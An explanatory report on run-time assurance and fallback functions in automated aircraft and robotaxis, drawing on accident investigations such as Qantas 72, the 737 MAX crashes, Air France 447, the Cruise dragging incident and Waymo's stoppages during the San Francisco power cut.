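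Even stopping in mid-air can be dangerous, because a rotor that descends into its own downwash can enter a *vortex ring state*, in which air circulates around the rotor and disturbs its thrust. According to the study's formula, this aircraft is at risk when it descends vertically at roughly 14 to 57 feet per second (4 to 17 m/s). Moving forward fast enough prevents the vortex from forming.

Suppose the aircraft is descending quickly towards a walled landing site. If it keeps moving forward, it may hit the wall, but if it brakes hard, it may lose the forward speed that keeps it out of the vortex ring state. The backup therefore has to choose a sequence of speeds that avoids both dangers.

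Peterson and colleagues derive the switching rule from three regions, each inside the one before:

1. In the *safe region*, the aircraft is more than 100 feet from any wall, outside the vortex ring state and able to reach a hover within two seconds.
2. In the *recoverable region*, the backup can bring the aircraft to a hover without leaving the safe region on the way.
3. In the *permitted region*, no command from the landing program could take the aircraft out of the recoverable region within 0.1 s, the longest time between checks.

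The monitor switches control to the backup when the aircraft leaves the permitted region. The reasoning is the same as in the example of one drone following another, but the backup is more difficult.

In their calculation, Peterson and colleagues treat the aircraft as a point that can accelerate at up to 2 g horizontally and 1 g vertically. Without help from drag or wing lift, an aircraft would need thrust of about 2.2 times its weight to brake at 2 g while holding its height. If it could brake at only 0.5 g, stopping from 60 feet per second would take 112 feet and nearly four seconds, instead of 28 feet and one second. They present the model as a demonstration of the method and say that a real design must account for the aircraft's aerodynamics and the delay in its controls.

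A polynomial fitted to simulated flights approximates the edge of the permitted region. Its average error is tiny, and it can be made to give the right decision for every simulated state, but the fit alone does not prove that it will do so for the states between them. The monitor also needs the aircraft's speed relative to the air, because an updraught can bring a rotor closer to the vortex ring state without changing the aircraft's speed relative to the ground.

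The study estimates that conventional development would require 880 software assurance activities and run-time assurance 848, a reduction of less than 4%. These counts do not measure cost, and the researchers found that defining the regions would take "substantial effort", which they left to further study to quantify. Most of the benefit would come later, when developers update the landing program without verifying the monitor and backup again. In one scenario, this reduced the activities needed for an update by up to a factor of seven.

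The backup also depends on the pilot, who must soon land the aircraft or fly it elsewhere because hovering drains the battery. The companies in the study's scenario hope to employ pilots with less training eventually, and the researchers expect them to certify the automatic controls as a primary system first. At that point, a hover followed by manual flight would no longer be an adequate backup.

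### A neural-network wingman

In formation flight, the monitor must also track a second aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. The trailing aircraft represents an unmanned wingman but would have a safety pilot on board.

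The design has three layers of protection. A run-time assurance filter alters the network's commands just enough to avoid a collision and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A second monitor checks quantities such as airspeed, angle of attack and structural load, and hands control to the safety pilot if any exceeds its limit. The pilot can also take over at any time.

The researchers examined what would happen if each signal between the parts of the system was wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or short. Much of the resulting list concerns the position report that the lead aircraft sends to the wingman. A sensor fault can make the report wrong, a radio fault can interrupt it, and a missing timestamp can leave the wingman unable to tell how old it is.

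If the lead aircraft can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², its position after *t* seconds without a report is uncertain by up to 5*t*² metres, which is 5 m after one second and 45 m after three. When the aircraft are close together, the design is meant to keep the wingman's nose at least 50 feet (15 m) behind the lead's tail, and the uncertainty reaches that distance in less than two seconds. The test plan reduces the problem by having the lead pilot fly planned manoeuvres with limited deviations.

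Hobbs and colleagues require both aircraft to check the reports for unreasonable values. Such a check catches a position that jumps by a kilometre, but not a plausible one that is wrong by 20 m. If the uncertainty becomes too large, the wingman must follow a contingency plan. The researchers leave these plans to later work and note that writing them is difficult and will generate further requirements.

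The analysis also showed that a requirement about how a test begins was missing. If the wingman is too close to the lead aircraft or the edge of the test area when the operator activates the system, the filter may have no safe command left. The researchers therefore added a check of the starting position, which corresponds to the first premise of the formal safety argument.

The layers can also interfere with each other. A hard turn to avoid a collision might exceed one of the second monitor's limits, and the monitor would then disconnect the filter mid-manoeuvre. The researchers want the filter to stay within those limits, and ask how much margin it needs to avoid triggering handovers to the pilot. They also adopt a requirement from the development of Auto GCAS that an automatic recovery must not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

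If the filter fails or finds no safe command, the safety pilot takes over. The test plan makes this reasonable by allowing flights only in daylight and good weather, with other traffic kept away. But the researchers list distraction, disorientation and loss of consciousness among the hazards, so the pilot is not a verified backup either. An operational wingman would have nobody on board, so its designers would have to replace the pilot with a function that can separate the two aircraft safely even when the other's exact position is unknown.

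## Aircraft accidents in which a protection function acted on false data

Many airliners have functions that keep the aircraft within its safe range of flight. Several of them depend on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When the measured angle passes a limit, the flight control computers push the nose down, whatever the pilot or autopilot is doing.

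This arrangement resembles run-time assurance. The pilot or autopilot acts as the complex function, the comparison with the limit is the monitor, and the nose-down command is the backup function. Accident investigators rarely use the term, and the comparison is imperfect because the same computers may also carry out the pilot's ordinary commands.

Pushing the nose down is simple and, with enough height, the right response when an aircraft is about to stall. But it can injure or kill people if the aircraft is flying normally. The backup's safety therefore depends on a correct measurement.

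### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained why in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The A330 measures the angle of attack with three sensors on the fuselage, each connected to its own data unit. For most measurements, the flight control computers use the median of the three units' values, so one wrong value has little effect. The median is less reliable for the angle of attack because one sensor is on the left and the other two are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

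The designers therefore used the average of the left sensor and one right-hand sensor, and compared all three as a check. If a value stayed too far from the median for more than a second, the computers rejected the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. If either of the two averaged values moved that far from the median even briefly, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 s, then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third.

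On flight 72, the first data unit began to transmit false values, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The computers filtered out almost all of these spikes. Simulations by Airbus reproduced how two of them got through:

1. A first spike in the left-hand value started the 1.2 s period, during which the computers used the last good value, 2.3°.
2. The spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
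3. A second spike, of 50.6°, was present when the 1.2 s ended. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3° from the right-hand sensor and got about 26°.
4. The stall protection moved the elevators (the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft) 4° nose-down. A second function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°.
5. For about 1.8 s, the pilots' sidesticks had no influence on the aircraft's pitch.

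The aircraft descended 690 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling. According to the ATSB, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a mode without the stall protection if the average of the two sensor readings had exceeded 30°, leaving only the 6° command. With the other sensor at 2.3°, a spike of 58° would have been enough to trigger the switch.

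The spare computers did not prevent a second pitch-down. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, but both channels used the false angle and disagreed only because they sampled it at slightly different times. This disagreement made the first computer stop controlling the elevators, but the computers that replaced it ran the same algorithm. Another series of spikes caused the second pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

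The monitor could have determined the safety variable correctly on this flight, because two units were working and the median of the three values would have been close to 2.3°. The fault was in the algorithm, which the designers had introduced in 1991 or 1992 to solve a problem found in flight testing. In their safety assessment, they had identified the danger of a false high angle causing a pitch-down, but not this sequence of spikes. The ATSB concluded that they could probably have found it by systematically examining the effect of every type of input, especially when the algorithm changed modes.

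Operating experience had not revealed the problem. In 2006, the same data unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft for 30 minutes with no reported effect on its flight path. In December 2008, after Airbus had issued a new procedure, the crew of another A330 with the same fault switched off the faulty air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later removed the 1.2 s period from the algorithm and added a check that rejects a unit if the angle of attack it reports oscillates.

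### The A321 near Bilbao: two frozen sensors outvote a working one

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao. As the aircraft passed 19,500 feet, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place at about 4.5°, while the third still worked, according to Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015).

The stall protection used the first two sensors. A value of 4.5° was below the angle-of-attack limit at first, but that limit falls as the aircraft gets faster relative to the speed of sound. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at 67.5% of the speed of sound, the limit was 4.2°, so the protection immediately became active and lowered the nose.

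The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the only working sensor because it disagreed with the other two.

Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle of attack until the protection is no longer needed. Here the sensors were frozen, so the measured angle could not fall. The dive also increased the speed, which lowered the limit further. Pulling the sidestick back still worked because it let the pilots demand a larger angle, up to a second limit that was 5.8° when the trouble began. But this limit also falls as speed increases. If it had dropped below the frozen value, the protection would have kept lowering the nose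 even with the sidestick fully back. Airbus later warned operators that this could happen.

The pilots had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to stay level. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who could see the three sensor values. The technicians first suggested switching off the third data unit, which belonged to the working sensor. This made no difference, so the crew turned it back on. The technicians then realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the second unit. This disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again, with nobody hurt.

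Voting failed because the two wrong values agreed. According to the ATSB, Airbus recognised when designing the A330 that two similar errors could make the computers reject a correct value. Airbus classed a simultaneous failure of two units as "extremely improbable", which for certification means less than once in a billion flight hours. That figure is hard to justify if cold and moisture can affect several sensors at once.

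Both frozen values stayed constant for minutes while the aircraft climbed, accelerated and turned, which was a clue that the sensors had failed. A monitor could look for this, but it would have to distinguish a frozen sensor from a working one in very steady flight.

Airbus issued an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three data units, and the European regulator, EASA, made it mandatory the next day. *Navigation* (2015), a later EASA directive, dealt with replacing the sensors on the A320 family.

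Six years earlier, frozen sensors had caused the opposite error on an A320 near Perpignan, France. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft, and froze three days later in flight. The crew did not know this and slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its low-speed protections. The protections did not respond, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. Frozen sensors can therefore cause either a false alarm or a missed detection, depending on the angle at which they freeze and what the aircraft does next.

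### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor at a time

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) originally used only one at a time. If the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS to adjust the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack, so it was not strictly a stall protection, but it worked on the same principle.

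On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea after take-off from Jakarta, killing 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). MCAS received its data from a single faulty sensor, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. Similar problems also occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but the crew's defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the cause.

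On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. Key.Aero reports 157 deaths. The summary of *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), by Ethiopia's investigators, the EAIB, describes a stall warning immediately after take-off and then four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded. The crew did not recover from the last one.

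MCAS used a signal that had no redundancy, so the design relied on the pilots to correct a false activation. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also did not examine repeated false activations. It had classed the effect of such a failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

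One short nose-down movement is much easier to correct than a series of them, particularly when other warnings are sounding and the crew does not understand the cause. The pilots were in effect a backup for the backup, and nobody had verified that they could recover from this situation.

Investigators disagreed about other parts of the Ethiopian accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and objected that the Ethiopian report left out this evidence. Aviation Week made another criticism in an article titled *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. These disputes affect judgments of how much the crew, the airline and the manufacturer contributed, but not the finding that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle of attack.

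Height made a large difference to how dangerous a false activation was. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection waits two seconds before it acts. The computers reject a faulty unit after one second, so spikes like those on flight 72 could not trigger the protection at that height. The ATSB reports that in simulations of a false pitch-down just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could act repeatedly soon after take-off, when the crew had little height in which to recover.

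The second crash led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to Flightradar24. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The new version acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. MCAS therefore has to turn off when its sensors disagree, even if the angle of attack really is too high. This is reasonable if pilots can fly safely without it. The crash of Air France flight 447 shows the danger of automation turning off when pilots cannot fly safely without it.

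### Air France 447: the automation withdraws

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying high over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes it used to measure airspeed. The aircraft lost reliable airspeed data, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not clearly understand what was happening. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

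The automation acted on false data in the other accidents, but in this one it detected that the data were unreliable and stopped acting. This prevented a response to a false airspeed, but left the pilots also without reliable airspeed data and with little time to understand the problem.

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers usually assume it is safe to disconnect the autopilot and return control to a human. The designers' safety analyses mostly do not examine this assumption. In run-time assurance terms, the pilots become the backup function without anyone proving that they can recover from every state in which they might receive control.

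Handing control to the crew can work well. In September 2015, the autopilot and automatic thrust of an A320 disconnected at about 8,500 feet after take-off from Perth, and several alerts appeared at once. The ATSB reports that the crew continued to 20,000 feet, levelled off to investigate and returned to the airport without injuries. But this is weak evidence that a handover would succeed when the crew has less information or a smaller margin for error.

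### Should the automation keep flying?

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that automation should not simply give up when a situation becomes difficult. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, he notes that human pilots hand over control explicitly, saying "your airplane" and "my airplane", while automation can hand the pilots a difficult situation without warning.

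Pilots who lose their airspeed data in cruise are supposed to keep the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust constant. Rushby argues that the automation on flight 447 could have done this, or better. The method does not need airspeed data, because gyroscopes measure the pitch and engine sensors indicate the thrust. If both stay constant in calm air, the speed should remain close to its last safe value. The crew would then have had time to investigate.

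Alves and colleagues suggest that a computer might improve on this by combining old air data with current groundspeed. For example, it could calculate the wind from the last reliable airspeed and use that to estimate the current airspeed. The estimate would become less accurate as the wind changed.

A backup mode that holds pitch and thrust without airspeed data is easy to program, but nobody can certify it as safe in the usual sense. That would require showing that it keeps the aircraft safe from every state in which it might take over. At high altitude, the speed at which the aircraft stalls is close to the speed at which dangerous buffeting begins. Without airspeed data, there is no way to show that the aircraft will stay between the two in all conditions.

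This creates a problem for regulators. Suppose an aircraft type loses all its airspeed data once in 100,000 flight hours, and crews who suddenly receive control then crash in one case out of 100. That is one accident in 10 million flight hours. If the automation kept control and crashed in only one case out of 1,000, the rate would fall to one in 100 million, which is still ten times the usual limit of one in a billion.

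Alves and colleagues therefore propose lower certification requirements for these emergencies. The aircraft would have to land as soon as possible, and air traffic control would treat it as if a pilot had declared an emergency. The proposal is sensible when every alternative is unproven, but it needs safeguards. Manufacturers could use the lower standard to avoid full verification of difficult cases that need it. The automation could also enter the emergency mode when nothing is wrong.

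To prevent false activation, Alves and colleagues suggest an independent monitor that compares the flight with a simple model of safe flying. The monitor would still need data that show whether the emergency is real, such as disagreement between airspeed sensors. But on the A321 near Bilbao, two frozen angle-of-attack sensors agreed, so a monitor that relied on their agreement would have accepted the false angle and left the stall protection active.

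### The accidents that protections prevent

Flight protections have probably prevented many more accidents than they have caused, which is one objection to drawing general lessons from these cases. There is evidence that they work as intended. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, describes an Air France A321's approach to Paris in July 2012. The aircraft's speed fell without the crew noticing, the stall protection activated, and the flight ended without damage.

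This is a good reason to keep such protections, but not to let them rely on unreliable data. Airbus corrected the A330's algorithm and kept its stall protection. The better comparison is therefore between a protection that checks its data well and one that does not. Stricter checks also have a drawback, because a protection that shuts down whenever its sensors disagree will sometimes be unavailable during a real stall.

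Nobody can tell from accident reports alone whether protection functions prevent more harm than they cause. As with the F-16's automatic recoveries, a count of successful interventions does not give a success rate. Investigators are also much more likely to examine a flight on which passengers are injured than one on which a protection function works as intended.

Qantas 72 is unusual because the fleet's flight hours are known. The ATSB found one such pitch-down in more than 28 million hours on the A330 and the closely related A340, a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This met the certification guidance for a "hazardous" failure, which allows up to 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a single event gives an imprecise estimate, and the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the limit.

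For the A321, the BFU had data from several sources, which had used different methods, on how often the readings of individual sensors stayed constant when they should have changed. When the BFU published its interim report, it had not yet determined how likely a similar incident was.

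## Road incidents in which the fallback manoeuvre was itself unsafe

Unlike an airliner in flight, a driverless car can stop when something goes wrong. Its backup function is therefore usually designed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which the car can wait for help, normally at a standstill. Because there is no driver on board to take over, designers need a response that works for many problems, from a failed sensor to a blocked road. Stopping also keeps the safety proof short, as it does for other machines that can come to rest.

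The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry document SAE J3016 defines it only as a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest achievable, and safety is outside the document's scope.

A stop is safe only if four things are true:

- The path to the stopping place is clear.
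- The car can stay there without endangering its passengers or blocking people who urgently need to pass, such as an ambulance crew.
- Drivers behind have enough warning and distance to stop or go round.
- Nobody is under the car, or close beside it, when it moves.

These conditions can conflict. If the car brakes to a halt in its lane, it travels the shortest distance but may block the road. If it pulls over, it clears the road but has to keep moving for longer, so it needs more information about its surroundings. On the motorway described earlier, the third condition failed because a truck was too close behind. On city streets, where traffic is slower, the other conditions have caused more trouble.

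### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from engineers, and Koopman combined the two into one timeline.

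The robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The pedestrian then entered the crosswalk against her signal.

| Time from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
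| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
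| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph |

The robotaxi sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. According to the engineers, the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

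The emergency stop worked, but late. The software could no longer reliably track the pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. This check did not depend on classifying the object correctly.

The software's next decision, to pull over, caused the dragging. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic, but a car that has run someone over must stay where it is. The software treated the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi began moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. A mapping error also contributed to the decision.

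The safety variable was the pedestrian's position. The robotaxi's own body blocked its lidar's view of part of the area next to and under it. But a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them. The robotaxi could use this information only through learned perception, which failed.

Remembering earlier data could have made up for this. The software had last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 s before the impact. A monitor that tracked every situation compatible with the recent data would have had to allow for her being under the robotaxi, so no sound monitor could have let it move. Staying put would have blocked a lane on a street with a 25 mph limit, which was a much smaller risk than moving.

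The accident therefore combined both failures of run-time assurance. The robotaxi had not located the pedestrian, and its fallback was safe only if she was not under the car. The engineers found no hardware or software failure, so they had no broken part to repair to prevent a similar accident.

The dragging ended early partly by luck. The pedestrian's body resisted the robotaxi's motion and made the left front wheel spin. This triggered a mode meant for vehicles that cannot move accurately, which gradually stopped the robotaxi. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

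*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that the designers may not have required this because Cruise, which had been heavily criticised for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, had a motive to clear the road quickly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and on 2 November the company recalled 950 vehicles.

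### Waymo's stoppages in the San Francisco power cut

Two years later, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had the opposite problem and waited too long. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait at the junction for the answer.

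According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It also reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself.

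SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 other cases. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and Waymo says ordinary congestion may have caused some of them.

The consequences for other people were sometimes serious. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists several:

- A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
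- Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.
- Stopped cars blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents and delayed one of them by 41 minutes.
- Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One city employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

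Other drivers can usually get round a single car waiting at a junction, but hundreds of cars doing this in one evening can close streets. Whether a stop was safe therefore depended on how many other cars had stopped, which a proof about one car would not cover. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked one another, so remote staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

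Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but the city says firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car out of their way. The city received most reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 pm, so suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. Cars in a marked region no longer need to contact a remote assistant at a dark signal, according to a Waymo product director in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

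This should prevent many unnecessary stops, but it also removes a human check when streets are dark and drivers are unpredictable. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without that check. However, Waymo counted only successful crossings and did not say how many an assistant had confirmed.

### Closed freeway lanes

On a freeway, stopping is more dangerous and a mistake about the road ahead leaves less time to correct it. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes:

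| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates its software and resumes on 25 June |
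| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events | None reported before the next events |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane events | California bars Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then pauses freeway rides nationwide |

The details for spring come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The recall covers 3,871 cars. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both.

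Failing to recognise the zone is a failure of observation. The other cause is a problem with the response, because a car, like an aircraft, can run into one hazard while avoiding another. The recall report does not give the number of events with each cause.

Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it helps only if the software detects a possible zone. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone.

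The problem continued in the autumn. Drawing on the documents for a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven events, none involving a collision or injury. The documents date the last three events to 9 November, but *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives 5 November as the date the three cars entered a closure on US Route 101.

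In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson says the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering active construction zones. The DMV also considered a car's apparent attempt to get past a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Its sensors could measure the distance to the patrol cars, but whether it could safely pass depended on why they were driving slowly.

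Once a car is in a closed lane, it has no good fallback, because it must either stop among workers and machinery or merge into fast traffic, possibly between cones. The safest solution is to keep cars out of closed lanes, which Waymo has done for now by taking its cars off freeways. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company is still working on a permanent remedy.

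Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. As in the Cruise accident, a person's disappearance from the sensor data did not mean it was safe to move. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

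According to Claims Journal, the US regulator is investigating whether an earlier update to Waymo's cars worked. The update was meant to make the cars wait behind school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, but Waymo says most of the violations occurred after it was in place.

### Remote staff and drivers as the backup

Companies often rely on people to handle situations that the software cannot. This backup works only if the request for help reaches the person, the person understands the scene, and the answer arrives in time.

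In the Cruise accident, remote staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, with a slight delay. But the robotaxi had started moving again after less than two seconds and was already dragging the pedestrian. Remote staff could have prevented this only if the car had stayed stopped until they could intervene. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 67 m in five seconds, so a remote assistant who needs that long cannot prevent an imminent collision, but can help once the car has stopped.

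During the power cut, many cars needed help at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose all 70 are available, all 829 cars are driving at the same time, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 14 assistants are busy at any time and no car has to wait.

Now suppose that each car asks after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can answer at most 70 requests a minute, so a car gets an answer on average once every

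$$\frac{829}{70} \approx 11.8\ \text{minutes}$$

Each vehicle drives for five minutes, waits almost six for an assistant, and spends one minute with the assistant. Keeping up with the requests would take about 138 assistants, ten times as many as on a normal day. These request rates are invented, but they show why a staffing level that works for independent problems can fail when one event affects the whole fleet.

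Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. The outage was therefore a common cause that could both increase the need for remote help and reduce its availability. More remote staff would not help a car that had lost its connection to them.

A driver inside the car avoids the communication delay. The engineers who analysed the Cruise accident acknowledge that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have braked before the first contact.

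But such a driver would have been watching the road. Someone who has been reading must look up, understand the situation and take the controls. If this takes five seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m, almost twice the distance to the obstacle in the motorway example. The automation would have to keep the car safe in the meantime, so the driver cannot replace a verified backup in an emergency. Pilots face the same difficulty when an autopilot disconnects without warning. Human drivers are also not always attentive. The driver of the Nissan hit the pedestrian without braking first and then fled.

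### Safer on average

Waymo's crash record seems hard to reconcile with these incidents. Rivers cites the company's claim, published in September 2026, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At a hearing in March, a Waymo representative put the reduction in San Francisco at 88% for crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

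A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still have a serious gap in its fallback. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and the fleet has five. If a fault in the fallback caused one more, the reduction would fall only from 95% to 94%. The overall crash rate is therefore a poor test of the fallback, which matters only in the few situations where normal driving has failed.

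The average still matters, because if the company withdrew the whole fleet to prevent that one crash and people drove the same distance instead, there would be 94 additional serious crashes. Restricting the cars only where the fallback is inadequate preserves most of the benefit. The DMV did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.

Crash comparisons also omit some harm. Neither the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late nor the cars that entered closed freeway lanes were in a collision. The figures also contain little information about rare disasters that could stop the whole fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that, after the response to the blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

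### What incident reports omit

Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the federal regulator omitted the most important part of the accident, the dragging, and the video the company showed to journalists ended at the moment of impact. These accounts showed a robotaxi that braked too late and gave no sign that its fallback manoeuvre was unsafe. The later investigations excluded safety engineering recommendations, and Cruise redacted parts of the engineers' analysis before releasing it. Koopman recommends assuming that both investigation reports present the company as favourably as possible.

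Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage figures for the power cut were confidential, but later released the totals. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the March hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars there were for each remote operator. The effects of the stops are hard to judge from the totals alone, because a two-minute stop on an empty street and a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance each count once.

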